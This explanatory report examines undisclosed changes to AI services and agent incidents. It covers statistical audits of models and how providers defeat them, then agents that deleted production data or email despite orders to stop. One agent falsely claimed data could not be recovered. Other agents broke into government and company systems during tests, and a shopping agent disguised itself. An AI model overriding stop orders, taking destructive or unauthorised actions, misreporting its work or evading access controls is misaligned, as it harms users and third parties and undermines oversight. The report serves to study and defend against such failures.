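Codex users could discover the rerouting because another model's name appeared in their logs. Most customers have only the text of the answers, and an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same question. To detect a change from the text alone, a customer has to show that the new answers differ from the old ones by more than this ordinary variation.

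### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The researchers, from Stanford and Berkeley, could ask both versions of each model the same questions because OpenAI still offered them through its API.

Their most famous result came from asking GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. At first they tested 500 numbers, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. It also reported a test of 500 composite numbers, in which the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". It concluded that GPT-4's default guess had changed, and that the model had been equally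 bad at the task all along.

The current version of the study includes 500 composite numbers, and on the full set GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The critics' composites were harder because the critics left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, so many were even, and the March version could apparently identify the easy ones.

The share of GPT-4's coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version scored 70%, compared with 52% for the March version. A customer whose software ran the answers directly would still have had a broken product, even though GPT-4 had not become worse at programming.

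In the same study, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. When the researchers ran the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% came from the change of version rather than ordinary variation.

### A test of model identity

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test, which works as follows:

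1. Choose some fixed prompts. The researchers used 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a reference copy of the model, and the same number from the service being tested.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the two sets is the average count within the reference set, plus the average within the service's set, minus twice the average between the sets.
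4. Work out how large a distance chance would produce. One way is to mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and measure again, perhaps 1,000 times.
5. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, conclude that the service differs from the reference.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the service ran the same model as the reference, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be close to zero.

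### Why a few chats cannot settle it

A simpler test shows why the number of answers matters. Suppose the old model gets a prompt wrong 10% of the time and a changed model would get it wrong 20% of the time. A developer sends the prompt repeatedly and suspects a change if the number of wrong answers reaches a set limit.

| Answers collected | Wrong answers needed to suspect a change | False alarm if nothing changed | Change missed |
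|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 33% |
| 50 | 8 | 12% | 19% |
| 200 | 30 | 2% | 3% |

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's error rate has risen from one in ten to one in five. A developer who checks only five answers will miss a real change about a third of the time, and if the model hasn't changed, will be wrong even more often. A user who has had a few bad chats has similarly weak evidence. Checking 200 answers makes the test reliable, but the developer must already know the old error rate, and few people record hundreds of answers before they suspect a problem.

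### What the test found in 2024

With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median statistical power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Complete model swaps were easier to detect, except between closely related models such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

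The researchers then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one model as offered by one company. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, and some were further from those weights than a different model would be. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, since a company may have quantized the model or made a mistake in its settings. But only two of the nine disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this interest and have published their code, so others can repeat the test.

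The result also depended on the prompts. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed with the Wikipedia passages but failed with coding problems, so customers should test a model on the kind of work they use it for.

This audit was possible because Meta publishes its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a reference copy of their main models, so customers of those companies can only compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. That may reveal a change, but it can't confirm that the service was running the right model to begin with.

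### How a provider can defeat such tests

The simplest way for a provider to avoid detection is to substitute another model only some of the time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues replaced a fifth of a model's answers with answers from a quantized copy, and the test from *Model Equality Testing* did no better than chance. The distance that the test measures depends on the square of the share replaced, so replacing one answer in five produces only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) of the distance that a full replacement would. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls replacing a small share the hard and economically relevant case, because the provider saves money while most answers stay the same.

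A provider can also recognise an audit, because test prompts are often public. It could send those prompts to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. *CertClaim* (2026), a method for checking coding agents, makes audits harder to recognise by taking its test tasks from the same software projects as the customer's ordinary requests.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that a line in the system prompt could usually make one company's model claim to be another's, and that models almost never gave their own size correctly.

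A strict test may also flag an honest provider that has changed nothing important, because the same model gives slightly different answers on different chips and software. *API-TAIL* therefore requires a method to keep false alarms to 10% or less for every honest provider it is tried on.

Outright cheating seems to be most common among unofficial resellers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a study in which about 45.8% of these resellers' endpoints failed an identity check. One sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the 2024 test on three resellers, warns that a pass does not prove a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers collected.

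None of these methods is well suited to the switches in Codex and ChatGPT. A router that acts only on suspicious or emotional messages would not reroute a Wikipedia passage, so the audit would find nothing wrong. To detect the switch, a customer would have to include messages that trigger the router, and sending them might get the customer's account flagged.

The strongest remedy, which requires the provider's help, is to run the model in a sealed area of a chip that can prove which model is there. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by less than 3% when the server was handling 64 requests at once. Customers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

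### Cheaper tests that run all the time

An audit covers only the day it was run, so customers need a cheap test to monitor a service continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than the token itself. The test could detect a single step of further training. At the prices the researchers used, running it hourly cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the 2024 test.

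The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so these figures don't show how often anyone replaced a model. It also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models.

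*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up method that needs only the text of a model's replies. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but these sometimes produce one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. The researchers find such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different replies. They tested the method on 131 endpoints and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

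### Anthropic's faults in August 2025

Developers can also fail to notice that their own service has changed. In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations.
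- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally inserted stray text, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code.
- A change deployed around the same time exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had consistently bad service while others noticed nothing.

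Anthropic's evaluations did not detect this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still finishes the task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change, but the growing number of reports did lead it to investigate.

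The first public account understated the scale. Willison (2025) quoted a status notice on 9 September that referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, added that one fault had also affected Opus 3. Anthropic did not publish the figures of 16% and 30% until its post-mortem on 17 September. It also said there that it never lowers quality because of demand, a claim outsiders cannot confirm.

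### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar episode followed within months. On 14 April 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on complaints about Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic explained the cause in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the models and servers were working properly, and the faults were in the software around them.

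| Date introduced | Change | Date reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to reduce delays | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 10 April |
| 16 April | A new system prompt instruction limited the length of answers | 20 April |

Anthropic had announced the first change in a message inside the product, and users could reverse it, though most didn't. The second change is closer to hidden automated authority, because Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier steps and users saw only that it had become forgetful. The bug got through code reviews and automated tests. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing external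 builds.

The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, and the drop appeared in one of them. Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending feedback or posting examples that engineers could reproduce.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. In 2026, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problem. It has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version. A customer who ran an identity test on the API that spring would have found nothing wrong, because none of the three changes affected the API.

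### Fixed versions and change logs

Many providers let developers request a fixed version of a model, usually identified by a date. This protects them from an update they didn't ask for, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. It does not fix everything else that affects the answer, and customers have to take the provider's word that the version has stayed the same. Providers also withdraw old versions. In 2023 OpenAI kept them for only a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*

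A change log lets customers check whether their problems began around the time of a change, but it can list only changes the company knows about and decides to record.

| What changes | Does a fixed version prevent it? | Does a change log reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Yes, until the old version is withdrawn | Yes, if the developer records it |
| A fault in the servers, as in August 2025 | No | Only once the developer has found it |
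| An app's instructions or settings, as in Claude Code | No | Yes, if the developer records it |
| A reseller substitutes a cheaper model | No | No |
| A classifier moves one request to another model | No | At most, that this can happen |

### A second sensor that reports late

These tests work somewhat like the second angle-of-attack sensor that the original MCAS did not use, because they give customers another source to compare with the service. The redesigned MCAS compares its sensors before it moves the stabilizer, but a customer usually runs a test after complaints have begun, when software has already used the answers. Even a good test shows only that the service has changed overall, and cannot show whether a particular answer came from the wrong model. A business could get closer to the redesigned MCAS by testing every hour and pausing its own software when the result changes. The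 cheaper methods make hourly testing affordable.

The baseline a customer compares against may also contain the fault. The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was wrong by 21 degrees from its first flight, so checking it against its own earlier readings would have shown nothing unusual. Similarly, a customer who can only compare today's answers with last month's from the same company would see nothing unusual if the fault was already there last month.

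## Agents that carried on after being told to stop

A user can check an AI product's answer before using it, but has less time to check an agent's actions, because the agent can delete files or send messages while the user is still reading about its last step. In two well-known cases, an agent kept changing or deleting things after its user had told it not to.

Both users knew that the agent could delete things, but they did not realise that their instructions were the only safeguard against it doing so, or how weak that safeguard was.

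### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. In July 2025 he spent more than 100 hours building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from requests in plain English. He declared a code freeze, which normally means nobody changes a system until further notice. Replit had no way to enforce one, so the freeze existed only as instructions to the agent. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite instructions that included eleven warnings in capital letters.

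Around the ninth day, some database queries came back empty, and the agent ran commands that deleted the production database. Lemkin lost records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. He had never imagined that the app used one database for both testing and live data, and he accepts some of the blame for that.

Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, its reply called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and mentioned panic. Such replies are weak evidence of the cause, as Grok's unreliable accounts of its own instructions showed. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the app, would not work. That was false, and he recovered the data. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

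Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this should "never be possible". The number of warnings and the order of events come from Lemkin's account.

### OpenClaw and the inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran it on a Mac mini. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post on X, which Willison reproduces.

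Her screenshots show the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and stopped it by ending every process on the machine.

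Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox, but The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quoted the agent as saying it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages. Archiving is reversible, and mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have recovered much of her mail, but her post gives no figure.

Yue blamed context compaction, in which software replaces an agent's long working record with a shorter summary. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. Her trial had never included the condition that caused the failure, much as Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS never included a faulty sensor.

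This is one user's report, and one detail doesn't fit well with its explanation that compaction removed the instruction. When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the model may only have been agreeing with her. But the instruction may also have survived compaction without the model following it. Either way, losing the first instruction can't explain why the agent carried on after three new ones.

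### How a summary loses an order

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the inbox case with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They asked an agent to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. Once the record passed 100,000 tokens, software compacted it. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to go on, but did not authorise any deletion.

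| Condition | Sessions | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After compaction | 100 | 30 |
| – summary dropped the order | 75 | 28 |
| – summary kept the order | 25 | 2 |
| After compaction, with the order repeated in the next message | 100 | 13 |

The results support Yue's explanation, since nearly all the deletions followed a summary that had dropped the order. But compaction is only part of the problem, because in the last row the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions when the order was in the newest message. The 100 sessions came from 20 random starting points with five different prompts each, so they are not fully independent. Other models may also behave differently.

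In broader tests by the same researchers, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. That figure comes mostly from small or open models, with constraints that the researchers had inserted into long records. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. This is probably closer to what users of leading coding agents experience, but the losses were uneven:

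| What the user specified | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What it should not do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent that forgets which feature it was building can check its files to find out, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payments folder" may exist only in the conversation. An agent can therefore keep working competently after losing such an instruction, which makes the loss hard for a user to notice.

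Later summaries build on earlier ones, so the loss tends to grow. On a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the rules on average and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the software instructed the model to preserve constraints. The loss also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. But cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, when the agents still had all three rules.

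Most popular agents compact their records by having a model summarize them, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). After a compaction, Codex warns users that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. Users can tell from this warning that something may be missing, but not whether it is the instruction to leave the live database alone.

### Why a stop message may not stop anything

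A message typed to an agent usually becomes more text for the model to weigh alongside everything else in its record. It also has to reach the model first. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a page of its documentation from after Yue's case, describes roughly this order:

1. The model requests one or more actions, such as a command that moves old mail to the trash.
2. The software runs them. A new message does not interrupt an action that is already running.
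3. When the actions finish, the software passes the message to the model.
4. The model decides what to do next, which may or may not be to stop.

One command in Yue's screenshots carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If the loop ran as a single action, a message sent during it could not reach the model until the loop finished. OpenClaw also has settings that hold new messages until the entire run ends, and an "interrupt" setting that aborts the run. Yue didn't mention in her post which setting she used.

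Yue apparently had a quicker way to stop the agent. Commenters told her that OpenClaw already treated a plain "stop" as a command, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Ordinary software would have recognised that word without asking the model to interpret it. If they were right, she failed to trigger the command because she wrote more than one word. The Lion Air 610 crew similarly had cutout switches within reach but no clear sign that it was time to use them.

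An agent can also do damage before anyone has time to tell it to stop. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. During cleanup, the agent followed folder shortcuts back to the originals and deleted about 55,550 files in just over 100 seconds, including 48,218 that it should have kept. At roughly 500 files a second, it would have deleted about 2,000 in the four seconds Boeing allowed its pilots to react. The account comes from a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is better as an illustration of speed than as evidence of how often this happens.

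Laboratory studies have found that some models will sometimes resist shutdown, but neither the Replit case nor the OpenClaw case needs that explanation.

### Access wider than the task

Yue wanted suggestions, which require permission to read mail but not to delete it. Lemkin wanted his system left alone for a while, but the agent could still write to the live database. In both cases, the agent's credentials (passwords or access tokens) allowed what the user had forbidden.

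A later case suggests that users may not know which credentials an agent can reach. In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, wrote that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task. It found an access token that the company hadn't realised was so powerful, then used it to delete the production database and its backups. Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* quotes the agent's reply, which cited a written rule against destructive git commands (git tracks versions of code). The agent had sent its command to a cloud service, so the rule, read literally, might not have covered it. These details come from Crane's account and the agent's explanation of its own actions, which deserves the same caution as the one from Replit's agent.

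Read-only access would have enforced what Lemkin and Yue asked for at the time. A read-only agent can't carry out deletions that a user later approves, but they could have granted wider access at that point. Permissions are less precise than instructions. For example, a user can ask an agent to delete newsletters but keep receipts, and few mail services could enforce that with an access setting.

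### Trim switches and cutout switches

MCAS resumed because the false sensor reading again met its condition for activating. An agent may resume because the order to stop is no longer in its record, or because the model gives the order too little weight. A correct sensor reading would have stopped MCAS every time, but repeating the order to Wang and colleagues' agent only reduced the deletions.

This also makes an agent harder to test. With the same false reading and the flaps up, MCAS would push the nose down on every flight. The inbox agent deleted mail in only 30 of 100 sessions, so a user who tested it twice after compaction would have had about a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of seeing nothing wrong.

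Typing "stop" to a model is closer to pressing the trim switches, which only interrupted MCAS. Ending the agent's process or revoking its credentials is closer to using the cutout switches, because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. That is why Yue's run to the Mac mini worked.

These measures share the weaknesses of the cutout switches:

- **They don't undo anything.** Cutting the power left the Ethiopian aircraft trimmed nose-down, and ending a process does not restore files. The developer Sebastien Guillemot stopped Claude while it was deleting 700 GB of his data, but too late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He recovered most of it from other records.
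- **They stop useful work too.** The pilots lost their electric trim. Yue ended everything running on the computer, and revoking a shared credential could break other software that uses it.
- **The problem can return with the power.** If a user restarts an agent with the same summary and the same access, the missing order is still missing.

A user may be able to revoke credentials from a phone, which is one advantage over ending the process. Revocation works only if the service promptly rejects the old credential and the agent has no other means of access. At PocketOS, revoking the credential meant for the task would not have disabled the powerful token the agent found.

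### What the vendors changed

Masad responded to Lemkin within days, announcing separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making them. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses the production one. This separation protects live data much better than another warning would, because it works even if the agent ignores instructions.

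The separation has gaps. Some older apps still use a previous database system, and Replit leaves their owners to create the separate production database when they publish. The separation also protects the data but not the code, which Lemkin had first tried to freeze. He welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

Replit provides a Stop control that interrupts an agent while it is working. Ordinary messages wait in a queue until the current turn finishes, unless the user chooses "Steer now". This difference matters because a user in a hurry may well type into the chat box first.

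OpenClaw changed its stop phrases within about two days of Yue's post. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and the exact phrase "do not do that", and began accepting trailing punctuation (OpenClaw, 2026). Two of Yue's three orders would now work. "Stop don't do anything" probably would not, because a stop phrase still has to be the whole message. A looser rule, though, might abort the run when someone writes "don't stop until you've checked the receipts".

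Yue's agent also wrote her rule into its memory file, which survives compaction. Wang and colleagues tested a more systematic version. A small model reads each user message, copies any lasting constraint to a separate list and attaches the list to every summary. This method kept more than 90% of constraints, and a model given the list chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of two-option questions.

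| Measure | What enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | The agent's database connection | Some older apps need manual setup |
| Planning-only mode | Replit's platform | Protects only while the user stays in it |
| Stop control or exact stop phrase | Ordinary software | Comes too late for finished actions |
| Memory file or list of constraints | The model | The model can read a rule and still break it |

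The evidence that the vendors' measures work comes mostly from the vendors' own descriptions of the design. Those descriptions are reasonable evidence for a separate database, since an agent cannot delete data it cannot reach, but weaker evidence for a stop control, whose value depends on how fast it acts during a real deletion.

### Which of the six features were present

| Feature | Replit, July 2025 | OpenClaw, February 2026 |
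|---|---|---|
| It overrides or replaces a person's choice | Yes: it changed code and deleted data during a freeze | Yes: it deleted mail it was only meant to assess |
| The person was not told | Partly: Lemkin knew it could change the app, but not that testing and live data shared a database | Partly: Yue had given it access, but had no warning that her order had gone |
| Nothing cross-checks its input | Yes: nothing independent checked the deletion against the freeze | Yes, apparently: nothing compared the summary with her original order |
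| It resumes after being overridden | Yes: it kept changing code after repeated warnings | Yes: it continued through three orders to stop |
| Its safety rests on an assumed human response | Partly: Lemkin had to know that rollback existed and doubt the agent's denial | Yes: Yue had to know the exact stop phrase or reach the computer |
| No working indicator reaches the person | Yes: the agent's report on recovery was false | Partly: she could see the commands, but not the missing order |

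Replit's agent comes closest to MCAS on the last feature. Its false report that the data could not be recovered could have done more harm than saying nothing, because Lemkin might have stopped looking for a backup that still existed.

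## Agents that acted on other people's systems without telling them

Jason Lemkin and Summer Yue chose their agents, could watch them work and could at least try to stop them. An organisation can do none of this when someone else's agent enters its systems uninvited. The company running the agent may be the only one that can report it, and sometimes that company hasn't noticed either.

### The Medicare statistics portal

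On 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in Canberra), OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened, partly from emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got past the site's restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public files.

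The damage seems to have been small. The portal holds no individual medical or financial records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, and the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or kept a way to regain access, though the agent had created a small test file on the server.

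Services Australia had in a sense already objected to what the agent was doing, because TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent was at first unable to get some of the information it requested. But software enforced that restriction, and nobody at the agency could object because nobody there knew that an agent was getting around it. The government's own systems missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as promising that investigators would look into why.

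### Ninety-seven days

OpenAI found the breach in August, during a retrospective search for misbehaviour by its models. The public learned of it six weeks later.

| Date in Australia | Who learned of the breach | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team | 54 |
| 10 September | Nobody yet: OpenAI's email arrived in a Services Australia inbox | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | 84 |
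| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute, among others | 92 |
| 24 September | The public | 97 |

More than half of this time passed before OpenAI noticed anything. The slow discovery is understandable, since its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but this also means OpenAI was running agents with internet access at a scale it could check only afterwards.

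The next 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI knew and had not told the Australian government. The company told ITPro it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But Services Australia confirmed the weakness within five days of the email, including a weekend, and started strengthening its defences before it had finished checking. An early, tentative warning would have let it start in August. Until the agency acted, the weakness was presumably open to anyone else who found it.

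OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, and the email went unread for about 35 hours, until staff made their daily check. OpenAI was fairly candid in the email, saying that one of its models had read parts of internal files and offering a briefing. Unlike the Lion Air captain, who left the most important symptoms out of his report after the evening flight to Jakarta, OpenAI included the important fact. But it sent the email to an inbox for routine reports, where staff began to sort it as a possible vulnerability.

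The government was responsible for the last two weeks of the delay, between the message reaching its inbox and the public finding out. Its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready, so they were also thinking about who would control the news. Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took "way too long" is still fair.

Parliament held a hearing on 6 October. The government ordered a rapid review by its agencies and set up a taskforce that will consider whether anyone committed a crime and whether existing law suits AI agents. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age writes that the breach has put the government in a stronger position to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

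There may have been other breaches. OpenAI acknowledged activity on several Australian government websites. In September, TechRadar named three more bodies that the agents might have affected, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, but nobody had confirmed this.

### Anthropic's tests on real organisations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

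A test of hacking ability normally has a model attack invented targets inside a closed environment, where a successful attack harms nobody. This depends on everything the model can reach being part of the test. If somebody misconfigures the environment so that it connects to the internet, the model may attack a real company while following the same instructions.

A model that mistakes a real target for part of an exercise is like MCAS on Lion Air 610, which acted as designed on a false angle-of-attack reading. Training the model to refuse real attacks gives limited protection in that case. In both systems, the later steps could work properly and still do harm because nothing had checked the initial assumption or reading.

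The model is badly placed to check whether a network is real. Most of its information about its surroundings comes from the people who set up the test, and they have good reason to make an invented network look like a real company's, so the two can be hard to tell apart from inside. Separate software would be a better check. Before a run starts, a program could try to contact an outside address and cancel the run if it gets an answer. During the run, a firewall could block every address that isn't on a list of test machines. These checks help only if they don't depend on the configuration that might be wrong.

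Such checks matter more as companies run more tests. If a mistake exposes one run in a million to the internet, a company that makes a billion runs should expect about 1,000 exposed runs. An independent check that catches 99% of those would leave about ten. These rates are invented, but OpenAI's review shows that a billion runs is realistic.

The organisations had not agreed to be targets. Security professionals who test a company's defences get permission first, which gives the company a chance to refuse, set limits or warn its own staff. A misconfigured evaluation unintentionally removes that chance. Anthropic's public disclosure came about three months after the earliest of these tests.

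Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, learned sooner that it was under attack, but identifying the attacker took longer. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

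### Amazon and the Comet shopping agent

In these incidents, no user had asked an agent to break in, but Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, is about an agent doing what its users wanted. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can log into a person's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon, which was not party to this arrangement, sued in November 2025.

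Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site. An agent can identify itself in its user-agent string, a line of text in which software names itself to a website. Amazon knew that Perplexity's Comet was shopping on its site, since it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to stop. But Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports Amazon's allegations that Comet broke both requirements and that Amazon could not distinguish Comet's visits from a person's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*, Amazon claimed that Perplexity disguised Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser.

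Amazon argued that this harmed its customers. In its complaint, quoted on the technical blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon warned that criminals could hijack the assistant and steal private data. It also objected that Comet spoiled the individualised shopping experience Amazon had spent decades curating.

Perplexity replied that software acting for a user is different from a crawler or scraper, which collects pages for its owner (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*). On this view, a shopper may send an assistant to a shop, and the shop has no say in whether that assistant is human. Perplexity also suspected that Amazon had a commercial motive, remarking that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

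Perplexity has a point about Amazon's motive, and Amazon's complaint about its curated experience tends to support it. But the right to send an assistant doesn't include a right to have it pass for somebody else. Comet could act for its users and still identify itself. The practical reason not to is that Amazon would then block it, but hiding the agent takes that decision away from Amazon. Amazon's security argument is stronger than its argument about the shopping experience, because a shop that can't recognise agents can't apply extra checks to them.

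### What the courts have decided

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet from password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, because it had not authorised the access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the account holders' permission did not change her finding. By 2 April the court had suspended the ban after an order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

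On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sets out its reasoning, which went roughly like this:

1. The Act punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation.
2. Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the one doing the accessing.
3. Users direct the assistant from their own computers, so on the evidence before the court it was they, and not Perplexity, who accessed Amazon.
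4. Amazon is therefore unlikely to win against Perplexity under this law.

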